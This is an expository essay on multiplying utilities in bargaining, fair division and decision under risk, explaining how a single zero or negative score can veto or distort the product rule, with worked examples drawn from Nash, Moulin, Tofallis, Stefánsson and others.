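# The zero veto in multiplied utilities: how one score of zero or below can cancel all the others

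## Why combine scores by multiplying them?

When a decision rule multiplies the scores that several parties give an option, one score of zero makes the product zero, however high the other scores are. This is the zero veto, and it lets a single party block an option that everyone else likes. Negative scores cause a different problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. People have still had reasons to use multiplication in bargaining theory, in the fair division of goods, and in ranking job candidates and countries.

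Aggregation is the problem of making one decision for several parties that rank the options differently. These parties, called sub-agents, may be people, such as two traders or the members of a hiring panel, or parts of a single decision-maker, such as a person's wish to work and wish to rest. Each sub-agent gives every option a numerical score, and an aggregation rule combines the scores for each option into one total. The option with the highest total wins.

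### Sums, products and logarithms

Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the scores that n sub-agents give an option, and let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be positive weights that add up to 1. The sum rule selects the option with the largest value of

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

and the product rule selects the option with the largest value of

u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ.

The product of the scores, each raised to its weight, is their weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the n-th root of the plain product. Taking a root does not change the order of positive numbers, so comparing the plain products gives the same ranking. Scores of 2 and 8 have an ordinary mean of 5 and a geometric mean of 4, while for scores of 5 and 5 both means are 5. The sum rule therefore ranks the two pairs equally, but the product rule ranks 5 and 5 higher.

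A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is

w₁ ln u₁ + w₂ ln u₂ + … + wₙ ln uₙ.

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the option with the largest product also has the largest weighted sum of logarithms. This holds only for positive scores, since zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. In the sum, a change in a score counts by its ratio rather than its absolute size, so raising a score from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 50 to 100. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply*, a tutorial on choosing by several criteria, therefore interprets the weights as percentages. If a score has a weight of 0.3, increasing it by 1% raises the product by about 0.3%.

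### What a utility number means

Economists call a score a utility when it represents a sub-agent's preferences. The standard way to obtain one, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, uses choices between gambles. Suppose Alice prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to nothing, and we set her utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for the Cadillac. If she is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the Cadillac and a 40% chance of nothing, her utility for the Buick is 0.6.

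The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Nash (1950) states in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. Alice's numbers could equally be 20, 80 and 120, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperature. The constant b moves the zero and the factor a changes the unit, and Alice's preferences don't determine either one.

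Each aggregation rule is sensitive to one of these free choices and indifferent to the other. Adding a constant to all of Alice's utilities raises the sum for every option by the same amount, so the sum rule does not need to know her zero. It does need to know her unit, because if she multiplies all her numbers by ten, the sum rule weighs her interests ten times as heavily. With the product rule it is the other way round. Multiply Bob's utilities by a positive constant c, and

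u_A^w_A × (c·u_B)^w_B = c^w_B × (u_A^w_A × u_B^w_B).

The factor c^w_B is the same for every option, so it does not change their order. Adding a constant to Bob's utilities can change the order, so the product rule needs a zero point for each party, and the choice of zero point greatly affects the veto.

In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on measuring group welfare, Moulin considers rules that combine individual utilities into one collective utility, treat everyone alike, and rise with each person's utility. He reports that among these rules, only the sum ranks outcomes the same way wherever each person's zero is set, and only the product does so whatever unit each person's utility is measured in.

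The unit matters in practice because people who add scores usually rescale them first, and there are several ways to do it. In an example from Tofallis, the first candidate scores 9 and 3 on two criteria and the second scores 1 and 8, with weights of 2/5 and 3/5. If the analyst divides each score by the highest on that criterion, the weighted sums are 0.625 and 0.644, so the second candidate wins. Dividing by the column total gives 0.524 and 0.476, so the first wins. Multiplication puts the first candidate ahead either way. Similarly, if one judge on a panel never gives more than 9 out of 10, that judge's scale doesn't affect the ranking under multiplication, and nobody has to correct for it.

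Moulin points out that under the sum rule a party gains influence by exaggerating how strongly it feels, and that the product rule prevents this. A party can still profit under the product rule by raising the level it counts as zero.

### Nash's bargaining solution

The best-known argument for the product comes from Nash's paper on two people who can each gain by cooperating. He supposed that they can agree on lotteries as well as on definite outcomes. The set of attainable utility pairs is then convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two attainable pairs is attainable too. He gave the value zero to each person's utility if they fail to cooperate. The usual name for that outcome is the disagreement point. If the utilities there are d₁ and d₂ on some other scale, Nash's solution is the attainable pair that maximises

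(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

among the pairs that leave neither person below the disagreement point. Nash restricted the theory to situations in which both people could gain.

He derived this formula from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle on an outcome when another is better for both.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would agree on a bargain from a large set, they agree on it from any smaller set that still contains it.
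- Symmetry: if the set of attainable pairs looks the same when the parties trade places, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the unit of either party's utility. (Nash built this into the set-up and did not list it among his numbered assumptions.)

To prove this, we take the attainable pair with the largest product and choose units that make it (1, 1). No attainable pair can then have a sum above 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, because near (1, 1) the product rises and falls with the sum. The attainable set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, so we can draw a large square around it that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on that line. In the square, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible agreement. The attainable set is part of the square and contains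 (1, 1), so by the independence condition (1, 1) is the agreement there too.

Nash illustrated the result with a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man assigns a value to each of the nine goods. In the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of the two gains is 60 and their sum is 17.

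Leaving the ball with Bill would bring the sum to 18. Several trades have that sum, so the sum rule ranks them equally, even though Jack's result ranges from a gain of 4 to a loss of 2. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences or the trade that the product rule selects. But under the sum rule, Jack would now get all of Bill's goods and Bill would get the pen at most, leaving Bill worse off than if he hadn't traded.

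Later theorists loosened the conditions. Without symmetry, the solution becomes a product with weights as exponents, which can stand for unequal bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with first proposing this version, in 1972. The independence condition has drawn more objections. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of axioms to derive a different unique solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could have gained. The product follows from Nash's axioms, but nobody has to accept them. Still, the product form is fairly robust. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) applies the independence condition only where the players' highest attainable utilities are the same in the two problems being compared, and the remaining solutions are still weighted products,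 with each utility divided by that player's maximum.

The product also measures how well a group is doing when nobody is bargaining, and it is then called Nash welfare. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) proved that it is the only social welfare function that meets their rationality criteria. They had to assume an "origin" to measure from, which is one of the worst states for every individual. Nash instead set zero at the failure to agree, which need not be terrible for anyone.

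### Splitting 100 dollars

The practical difference between the rules shows most clearly when two people divide a sum of money. Let Alice receive x dollars and Bob 100 − x, and let each value money linearly, so that every extra dollar is worth as much as the one before. The weighted sum is

w_A·x + w_B·(100 − x).

The weighted sum is a straight line in x, so whoever has the larger weight, Alice or Bob, gets everything. With equal weights the line is flat and every split scores the same, including 100 and 0. No choice of weights makes the sum rule prefer a compromise to both extremes.

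If Alice gets x of 100 dollars and Bob gets the rest, the weighted product is x^w_A × (100 − x)^w_B. Its logarithm is largest where w_A/x = w_B/(100 − x). Since the weights add up to 1, that point is x = 100·w_A, so the money is divided in proportion to the weights. With equal weights, the best split is the one with the largest product of the two shares, which is 2,500 for 50 and 50, 2,400 for 60 and 40, and 0 for 100 and 0. The best split stays the same if Bob counts his share in cents, whereas an equally weighted sum would then give him all the money.

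In Moulin's version with more people, the users of a fitness room share one radio, and each likes exactly one of five stations. Under the sum rule, the most popular station plays all day. Under a rule based only on the worst-off listener, each station plays a fifth of the time, whether it has one fan or twenty. The product rule gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, as if each person chose the station for an equal part of the day.

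Moulin himself says that proportional shares are not always attractive. Suppose five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one. A rescuer who applied the same arithmetic to the chances of rescue would draw lots, giving each boat a chance proportional to the number of people aboard. Moulin thinks that almost anyone would go to the fullest boat, and that this choice, which follows from the sum rule, is right. The case for multiplying is strongest where the scores stand for tastes or claims that no one can compare on a common scale. It is weaker here because most people are willing to add up lives saved.

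Multiplication also favours compromise when the options are fixed and there is nothing to divide. Suppose three candidates score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4, 4). With any weights that add up to 1, the all-rounder loses under the sum rule, because it scores 4 and one of the lopsided candidates always scores at least 5. With equal weights, the all-rounder wins under the product rule, by 16 to 9. Tofallis cites an account of a Polish law that required organisers of public tenders to be more open about their weights. According to that account, the organisers then had to accept either the cheapest offer, which was the worst in quality, or the best offer, which was the most expensive.

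Tofallis suggests choosing between the rules by asking whether you would keep trading away one criterion for another at a fixed rate until none of the first was left. Adding is appropriate if you would, but otherwise it misdescribes your preferences. The United Nations Development Programme faced a similar question about its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Critics objected that adding the three treated them as perfect substitutes, and in 2010 the programme switched to multiplication.

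Multiplying utilities favours compromise, but this can conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose Alice and Bob want the same hat, and each has a utility of one with it and zero without it. Giving the hat to either of them makes the product zero, while tossing a fair coin for it gives each an expected utility of one half and a product of one quarter. The product rule, applied to expected utilities, therefore prefers the coin toss to both of its possible results. A decision-maker who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms cannot have that preference, because for such a person a gamble is never better than its best possible result. Harsanyi used these axioms to argue for adding utilities instead. If a group's choices satisfy them and also respect unanimous preferences, the choices must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Defenders of the product reply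 that a group, unlike a single person, has a reason to break the axioms, which is fairness between its members. That is plausible for Alice and Bob, but it is less clear how far it applies to the competing wishes of one person.

### Garrabrant's reconciliation

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, offers a defence of multiplying that does not start from bargaining. He imagines someone who must choose for a whole population without knowing which member they will be. A utilitarian in that position maximises the average utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the utility of whoever comes off worst. Both need a unit for each person's utility. The utilitarian also needs the probabilities, and the egalitarian also needs a zero for each person. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of settling the probabilities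 and the zeros, but the units are the hard part.

He showed that units can be chosen so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same action, which is also the one the product rule selects. This holds if the probabilities and zeros are given, the chooser may randomise, and some available action gives everyone positive utility.

Suppose Alice and Bob split the 100 dollars with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the product rule gives her 70 dollars and him 30. If we measure her utility in units of 70 dollars and his in units of 30, both have a utility of exactly 1. If Alice gets x dollars, the weighted sum is 0.7 × x/70 + 0.3 × (100 − x)/30, which equals 1 for every x, so the utilitarian has no objection to 70 and 30. Any other split puts either Alice or Bob below 1, so the egalitarian insists on 70 and 30.

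The general proof works the same way. We start with the action that has the largest weighted product and choose units in which everyone's utility is 1. If another action had a weighted average above 1, mixing a small chance of it into the starting action would raise the weighted sum of logarithms, because ln u is approximately u − 1 when u is close to 1. But the starting action already has the largest such sum, so no action has a weighted average above 1. So nobody can rise above 1 unless someone else falls below it, which answers the egalitarian's question.

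Lloyd Shapley set a precedent for this idea in 1969, when he linked Nash's solution to the utilitarian and egalitarian ones by putting weights on individual utilities (Matveenko, *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*). The argument is weaker than it may sound, because the units are derived from the answer. Someone who already had a firm view of how Alice's happiness compares with Bob's would have no reason to give it up for units chosen to make two principles agree. For someone with no such view, the argument is a good reason to multiply, provided that the condition about positive utility holds. If every action leaves somebody at zero, no change of unit will turn that zero into a 1.

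### Four options

The arguments for multiplying all require positive scores, or gains that are positive for everyone at once. Suppose three equally weighted sub-agents score four options, and some of the scores are zero or negative.

| Option | Scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 |
| B | 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 10, −3, −3 | 4 | 90 |

The sum rule ranks them B, A, D, C. The product rule ranks D first and A second, with B and C tied for last. It puts A above B because multiplying favors compromise, a preference many people would share. The other results are harder to defend. B ties with C because a single zero makes the whole product zero, and D wins because its two minus signs cancel. This report is about the products for B, C and D, which are 0, 0 and 90.

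## What happens when one score reaches zero?

The product rule ranks options B (10, 10, 0) and C (1, 1, 0) equally because both products are zero. But moving from C to B is a Pareto improvement, since two parties gain and nobody loses, so almost everyone would accept that B is better.

### Ties between unequal options

If one sub-agent's score is zero, the product is zero whatever the other scores are, so (1000, 1000, 0) ties with (0, 0, 0). An option with scores of (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) is almost worthless to every sub-agent, but its product is one billionth, so it ranks above both.

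Suppose we replace the third sub-agent's zero with a small positive number ε. The product is then 100ε for B and ε for C, so B's product is a hundred times as large however small ε is. The advantage disappears only when ε is exactly zero. If we add logarithms instead of multiplying, ln ε appears in both sums and cancels when we compare them. At zero, both sums are minus infinity, so they no longer rank B above C.

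The product rule never ranks B below C, though, because a Pareto improvement never lowers the product when no score is negative. If some option gives everyone a positive score, the winner has a positive product, and any Pareto improvement on it would have a larger one. So if A is available, the tie between B and C matters only if A later becomes unavailable and the group needs a second choice. The problem is serious when every option leaves somebody at zero.

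This happens easily when people share out things that they cannot split. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, give an example with three people and three goods. The first two people want only the first good, which is worth 1 to each of them. The third person has no use for it but values the other two goods at 1 each. There are 27 ways to hand out the goods, and the product is zero for all of them, because only one of the first two people can have the good they both want. Three of the 27 are:

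| Allocation | Values | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The third person gets everything | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |
| The first person gets the first two goods, the third person gets the last | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| The first person gets the first good, the third person gets the other two | 1, 0, 2 | 0 |

The last allocation is a Pareto improvement on both of the others, but someone who only compares products could pick any of the three. Researchers in fair division have therefore amended the definition of maximum Nash welfare. According to *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), an allocation with maximum Nash welfare first gives as many people as possible something of positive value, then maximises the product of those people's utilities.

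### Scores close to zero

A score near zero can dominate the total. A sub-agent with weight w and score u contributes w ln u to the logarithm of the product. The slope of that term is w/u, which is 0.1w at a score of 10 and 100w at a score of 0.01. A tiny gain for a sub-agent at 0.01 therefore counts a thousand times as much as the same gain for an equally weighted sub-agent at 10. Only ratios matter, so raising a score from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the logarithm as raising an equally weighted score from 5 to 10.

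With equal weights, an option with scores of (10, 10, 0.01) has a product of 1, while (2, 2, 0.3) has a product of 1.2 and ranks higher. The first two sub-agents lose 8 points each so that the third can gain 0.29. This trade may be right if the scores measure food and the third sub-agent is starving. The product rule's sensitivity to scores near zero also makes it divide money instead of giving it all to one person.

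However, the steep slope also makes the ranking very sensitive to measurement errors in the small scores. An error of 0.005 in a score of 0.01 raises or lowers the product by 50%, while the same error in a score of 10 changes it by only 0.05%.

When scores have a maximum, a low score can also work as a veto. If the maximum is 10, the first two sub-agents can contribute at most 10 × 10 = 100, so an option needs more than 0.64 from the third to beat A's product of 64. A third sub-agent who wants A to win can therefore give every other option 0.6. Unlike a zero, a score of 0.6 preserves the differences between those other options, so (10, 10, 0.6) still ranks above (1, 1, 0.6).

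### Why a small weight does not remove the veto

An obvious response is to give the third sub-agent less weight. Suppose the first two have weights of 0.495 each and the third has 0.01. Option A still totals 4, since all its scores are 4. The table shows what happens to an option with scores of (10, 10, u) as u falls.

| Third score u | u^0.01 | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 10.0 |
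| 0.01 | 0.95 | 9.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.87 | 8.5 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the third score from 10 to one millionth reduces the option's total by about 15%, and the option still easily beats A. If the score then falls to zero, the total does too. Because its weight is small, the third sub-agent has little effect on the total unless its score is zero.

The curve is continuous, because u^0.01 approaches zero as u does. But it approaches so slowly that u must fall below about 10⁻³⁹ before A overtakes. People don't enter scores that small, so in practice the total jumps from 8.5 to 0. This happens because the exponent multiplies the logarithm of u by a hundredth. The logarithm of one millionth is about −13.8, and a hundredth of that is only −0.14, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a hundredth of that is still minus infinity.

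A sub-agent with a weight of exactly zero has no effect on the total, but one with any positive weight, however small, can bring the total to zero. Suppose a hiring panel gives handwriting a weight of 0.01, intending it to settle only close calls. A candidate who gets a zero for handwriting still ranks below everyone who has no zeros. Rounding can also create a zero. At the same weight, a score of 0.004 lowers a candidate's total by about 5% compared with a score of 1, but if the panel rounds scores to two decimal places, the score and the total both become zero.

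### Gambles with a small chance of zero

The same arithmetic applies to a single decision-maker facing uncertainty. Instead of multiplying across sub-agents, one can multiply across the possible outcomes of a gamble, using their probabilities as the exponents. If the outcomes have scores u₁, …, uₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the gamble is then worth

u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × … × uₙ^pₙ

instead of the expected utility p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, explores what it would be like to make ethical decisions this way.

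Repeated investment gives one reason to multiply. Suppose each toss of a coin either doubles an investor's wealth or cuts it to 40%, and she always reinvests everything. Her expected wealth grows by 20% per toss. But one win and one loss together leave her with 80% of what she had, so over a long series of tosses she will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. The geometric mean of the two factors, about 0.89, describes her prospects better. If the bad result wipes her out, the geometric mean is zero, which is also correct, because sooner or later she will have nothing left to invest. It's less obvious why a gamble she takes only once should be worth zero.

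The effect of a possible zero depends on where we multiply. When Alice and Bob tossed a coin for a hat, the possible zero didn't make the product zero, because we averaged over outcomes before multiplying. If we multiply over outcomes instead, Alice's prospect is worth 1^½ × 0^½ = 0, even though she has an even chance of getting the hat. It would still be worth zero if her chance of missing out were one in a billion.

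This breaks continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The axiom applies to three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst. As Stefánsson states it in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, there must be some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a rational person is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

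Suppose the three outcomes score 10, 9 and 0, and a person can have the middle one for certain or take a gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. By expected utility, the gamble is worth 10p, so the person is indifferent at p = 0.9. By the product, it is worth 10^p × 0^(1−p), which is zero for every p below 1 and 10 at p = 1, so no probability makes it worth exactly 9. If the worst outcome scored one millionth instead of zero, the person would be indifferent at a p of about 0.993.

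Many people think that continuity is wrong anyway. Stefánsson collects some of their examples. Would you accept any risk of death to make an already excellent life marginally better? Would you risk a lifetime income of zero for one more dollar a year? Should a social planner risk human extinction to give one person an extra minute of happy life? Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) remark in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that practically every decision theory textbook mentions this kind of objection. They report that a typical answer is that such a risk may be acceptable if it is small enough, say one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

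People also take risks of this kind all the time. In Stefánsson's example, someone goes back across the street for a £5 note they dropped, although a car might kill them. He replies that this does not prove that refusing would be irrational, and that people who take the risk may not even think of the danger.

Still, he shows that the intuition against continuity is hard to combine with other things its defenders probably believe. Suppose we rank all outcomes from worst to best in small steps, and a decision-maker accepts two claims. First, any outcome is as good as some gamble between its two neighbours in the ranking. Second, if the bad result of a gamble becomes one step worse, a higher chance of the good result can make up for it. She is then indifferent between the second-best outcome and some gamble between the best and the third-best. We can make the bad result of that gamble worse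 one step at a time, each time raising the chance of the best outcome enough to keep her indifferent, until the bad result is the worst outcome of all. So she would risk a catastrophe for the smallest possible improvement, which is what she wanted to rule out.

To avoid this conclusion, Stefánsson suggests a threshold below which outcomes are catastrophic and the small trade-offs no longer apply. Multiplying the scores creates such a threshold, with zero as the only catastrophe. But zero is a strange place for it. If the scores are lifetime incomes, a higher chance of riches can make up for a risk of earning one penny but not for any risk of earning nothing.

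The product is also stricter than the intuition requires. Someone can refuse to risk death for a slightly better life and still accept a tiny risk of death for an enormous improvement, or to escape a miserable life. Stefánsson himself finds it too extreme to reject every gamble that risks catastrophe, whatever the possible gain, even for someone already well off. Under the product, a guaranteed score of 0.01 is better than a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of a million and a 0.0001% chance of zero.

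Gustafsson offers a different argument for continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He considers someone who likes two candy bars better than one but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Suppose this person holds a gamble that almost certainly gives them two candy bars and otherwise kills them. They would pay the same fixed amount to swap it for two candy bars with no risk, however close to zero the risk was. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". In a real money pump, the victim pays for something they could have kept for free, but here the person gets rid of a small risk. He therefore needs an additional principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small benefit, and he concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps.

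A commenter on the LessWrong essay replies that this argument is persuasive only if you already accept a weaker form of continuity. That seems logically right. It is harder to defend how much someone who follows the product would give up to avoid a tiny chance of zero. They would trade a gamble that yields 10, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of zero, for a certain 0.01.

### When every gamble could end at zero

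A person who follows the product can avoid all of these gambles only if safer options exist. Many people who reason with probabilities think we should never give a possible event a probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could change our minds about it. On this view, if some possible outcome has a score of zero, every action has at least a tiny chance of leading to it. According to the essay, all real gambles would then be worth zero.

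Suppose one action gives a score of 10 with a probability of 99.9999% and zero otherwise, and another gives a score of 1 with a probability of 1% and zero otherwise. The first is clearly better, since it offers a higher score and a far greater chance of getting it. But multiplying the scores across possible outcomes gives zero for both actions, so they tie. B and C tied in the same way when the scores came from sub-agents, but here there may be no option like A with a positive product to choose instead.

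One commenter replies that people do not ultimately care about money, so even being left penniless would have a utility above zero. If every outcome has a positive score, the products differ again and continuity holds. This amounts to setting a minimum score, and the decision may depend on how low that minimum is. It also defeats the original purpose of the zero, which was to treat some outcomes as so bad that they should be avoided no matter what must be given up.

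Another option is to choose the action with the lowest probability of zero and use the product of the remaining scores only to break ties. That gives the right answer for the two actions above. But real actions will rarely have exactly the same probability of ending at zero, so the tie-breaker would almost never matter. If death scores zero, a person following this rule would organise their whole life around survival, and would not go back for the £5 note, or for five million pounds, if doing so made death even slightly more likely. Stefánsson cites a rule of this type in ethics, Nick Bostrom's "maxipok", which recommends maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Someone might accept such a rule for human extinction, but it is far less attractive when applied to every score that can reach zero.

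### Is the sum rule just as fanatical?

A defender of the product can point out that maximising expected utility has extreme consequences too. Suppose we had a 51% chance of adding a second populated Earth and a 49% risk of destroying the one we have. If each populated Earth has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.02, so someone who maximises expected utility must take it. Someone who maximises the product must refuse, because losing Earth would score 0 and make the whole product zero. Most people would probably refuse too. They might reconsider if the risk were one in a trillion, but the product would still be zero.

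Philosophers call a decision-maker fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what they do. The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and offers a minute chance of a vast reward. If the reward is large enough, paying maximises expected utility, although the payer will almost certainly lose the money. The LessWrong essay compares this with the effect of a zero score on the product. In both cases, the decision-maker accepts a near-certain loss because of something that will almost certainly never happen.

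The comparison is only partly right. Suppose someone with a utility of 10 can give up 1 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize. Under expected utility, the gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 999. Under the product rule, the prize has to be about 5 × 10⁴⁶. So when scores stay positive, someone who follows the product rule is much harder to exploit than someone who follows expected utility. But if the stake is the full 10, no prize is large enough under the product rule, even with a 99.9999% chance of winning.

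Under the sum rule, any finite prize stops being worth a given payment once its probability is low enough. Under the product rule, a zero cancels the other scores however improbable it is. The sum rule's equivalent would be an outcome with a utility of minus infinity, as the essay's author acknowledges in the comments. Another commenter objects that if we allow outcomes to avoid no matter what, we should also allow outcomes to achieve no matter what, and that a gamble containing both makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory, so the sum rule has a serious problem here too. In practice, though, people often give scores of zero and never give infinite ones. Capping scores at 10 stops Pascal's mugging, because a one-in-a-million chance can then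 add at most 0.00001 to the expected score, but it doesn't stop a zero from cancelling the other scores under the product rule.

Expected utility can also produce an extreme fear of ruin. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) studies investors who choose a strategy once and let their wealth grow or shrink over a very long period. It starts with a standard family of utility functions, in which investors feel the same about a given percentage gain or loss however wealthy they are. When investors are moderately averse to risk, the best strategy depends on an unusually lucky mix of good and bad years, and when they are more averse, it depends on an unusually unlucky one. The probability of either mix approaches zero as the period gets longer. Adding utilities, as expected utility does, can therefore produce either hope or fear about improbable events, depending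 on the utility function.

In 1956, John Kelly recommended that long-run investors maximise the geometric mean of their wealth, which leads to a strategy for the typical mix of years. Multiplying here makes a decision less dependent on improbable events. But in Eden and colleagues' model, wealth can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. If an asset had even a tiny chance of losing all its value in some year, an investor who followed Kelly's rule would never put all her wealth into it, whatever it paid in every other year.

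## What happens when scores can be negative?

With a score of zero, good and poor options can tie under the product rule. With a negative score, the poor option can win.

### One negative score

Suppose the third sub-agent scores B and C at −1 instead of zero. B is now (10, 10, −1), with a product of −100, and C is (1, 1, −1), with a product of −1. The product rule therefore ranks C above B, even though moving from C to B is a Pareto improvement, since two sub-agents prefer B and the third is indifferent.

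An option can rise in the ranking by becoming worse for everyone. If its scores fall from (10, 10, −0.1) to (1, 1, −5), their product rises from −10 to −5.

The third sub-agent's score multiplies the product of the other two, so if it is negative and the others are positive, every gain for the first two sub-agents pushes the total further below zero. If this is true of every option, the rule favours those that give the first two very little.

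A still beats B and C because its product is positive. As with zeros, one negative score per option does serious damage only when the group has no option like A. Two negative scores can do damage even when A is available.

### Two negative scores

Option D (10, −3, −3) harms two of the three sub-agents, but it beats A by 90 to 64 because its two minus signs cancel. If D became worse for both of them, at (10, −4, −4), its product would rise to 160. If it became better for one of them, at (10, −2, −3), its product would fall to 60 and A would win.

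When no score is zero, the product is negative if an odd number of scores are negative, and positive otherwise. Suppose a fourth sub-agent joins and gives every option a score of −1. The products for A and D become −64 and −90, so the choice switches from D to A, even though the newcomer has no preference between them. If the newcomer had given every option a score of 1, D would have stayed ahead.

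Nash's bargaining solution avoids these results because it applies only to outcomes that leave neither person below the disagreement point. Without that restriction, his formula would rank a loss of 5 for each person as equal to a gain of 5 for each. So anyone who uses the product has to check the signs of the scores first. Among our four options, this check removes D, and A wins. But it doesn't help a group whose options all have negative scores, such as housemates dividing up unpleasant chores.

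### Negative scores with fractional weights

The weighted product rule raises each score to a power. A fractional power of a negative number is usually a complex number, which includes a multiple of i, the square root of −1. With weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the weighted product is about 2.9 + 4.1i for the scores (10, 10, −1) and about 0.6 + 0.8i for (1, 1, −1). Complex numbers have no order that fits the rules of arithmetic, so neither option ranks above the other.

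We could compare the sizes of the two complex numbers, which are about 5 and 1. But this method counts harm as benefit, because these sizes are the totals we would get if the third score were 1 instead of −1. With three equal weights, we could instead use the real cube roots, −4.6 and −1, but then the poor option wins again.

If every score is negative, the weighted product is a real number again. Each minus sign contributes a factor of −1 raised to that sub-agent's weight, and since the weights add up to 1, these factors multiply to −1. The scores (−2, −2) therefore give −2 and (−5, −5) give −5, so the smaller losses rank higher, as they should. The plain products, 4 and 25, rank them the wrong way round. The weighted rule therefore seems to work when everyone loses, but it amounts to minimising the weighted product of the losses, which has a serious flaw of its own.

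### When a reversal is correct

Multiplying by a negative number reverses a ranking, which is sometimes the right result. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, the length of a life multiplied by a number for its quality. Perfect health has a quality of 1, and a state as bad as death has a quality of 0. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven. States worse than death have a negative quality. At −0.5, two years count as −1 and ten years as −5, so the longer life ranks lower, as it should.

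Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, take this reversal as a reason to multiply. Their other reason is that all health states should be equally good at a duration of zero, since quality of life makes no difference to someone with no time left to live. They call this the zero-condition and argue that nobody could violate it, because zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are the same thing. This tie at zero is therefore correct, unlike the one between B and C.

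They then show that the multiplication follows from a few assumptions. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, in any fixed state of health, cares only about the average length of life that a gamble offers. For each health state, utility is then a straight line V × T + A, where T is the number of years and V and A depend on the state. The zero-condition makes all these lines meet at T = 0, so A is the same for every state and we can set it to zero. That leaves V × T, quality times duration, and the argument doesn't require V to be positive.

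The lines can also be curved, as long as people's attitudes to gambles over length of life are the same in every state that differs from death. The curve then turns upside down for states worse than death, so someone who avoids risks with the length of a good life would seek risks with the length of a terrible one.

This justification does not carry over to sub-agents, because Bob's score does not determine whether a gain for Alice is good or bad. In the health model, quality and duration describe one person's life, and quality determines whether more time is good or bad for that person. The two factors are also never both negative, because duration cannot be. To justify the product for (10, −3, −3), we would have to believe that a loss to one sub-agent turns another's loss into a benefit.

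Even in medicine, the sign of one factor may not determine whether more of another is good. Miyamoto and colleagues mention a patient who found his state of health almost intolerable but wanted to live five more years to see his son graduate from high school. For someone like him, extra time may be good up to a point and bad after it. A single number for quality can't be both positive and negative, so the model does not fit his preferences.

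### Dividing unpleasant work

When people divide work that none of them likes, nobody can have a positive score. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide 10 hours of work and dislike every hour equally. If Alice does x hours, their burdens are x and 10 − x, whose product is x(10 − x).

When every score is negative, the weighted product rule makes the product of the burdens as small as possible, which seems natural because burdens are bad. But the smallest product is zero, which we get by giving all 10 hours to one person. This reverses the zero veto, because one person with no burden now makes the product the best possible, however much the others have to do. With three people, burdens of (0, 5, 5) and (0, 500, 500) tie for best.

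Minimising the product of burdens can also give a chore to the person who minds it most. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Matching Markets with Chores*, describe two people who must share two chores. Suppose the first chore is a burden of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and the second is a burden of 100 for Alice and 1 for Bob. If Alice does the first, both have a burden of 1 and the product is 1. If she does the second, the burdens are 100 and 0 and the product is 0. Minimising the product therefore gives Alice the second chore, although she would much rather do the first.

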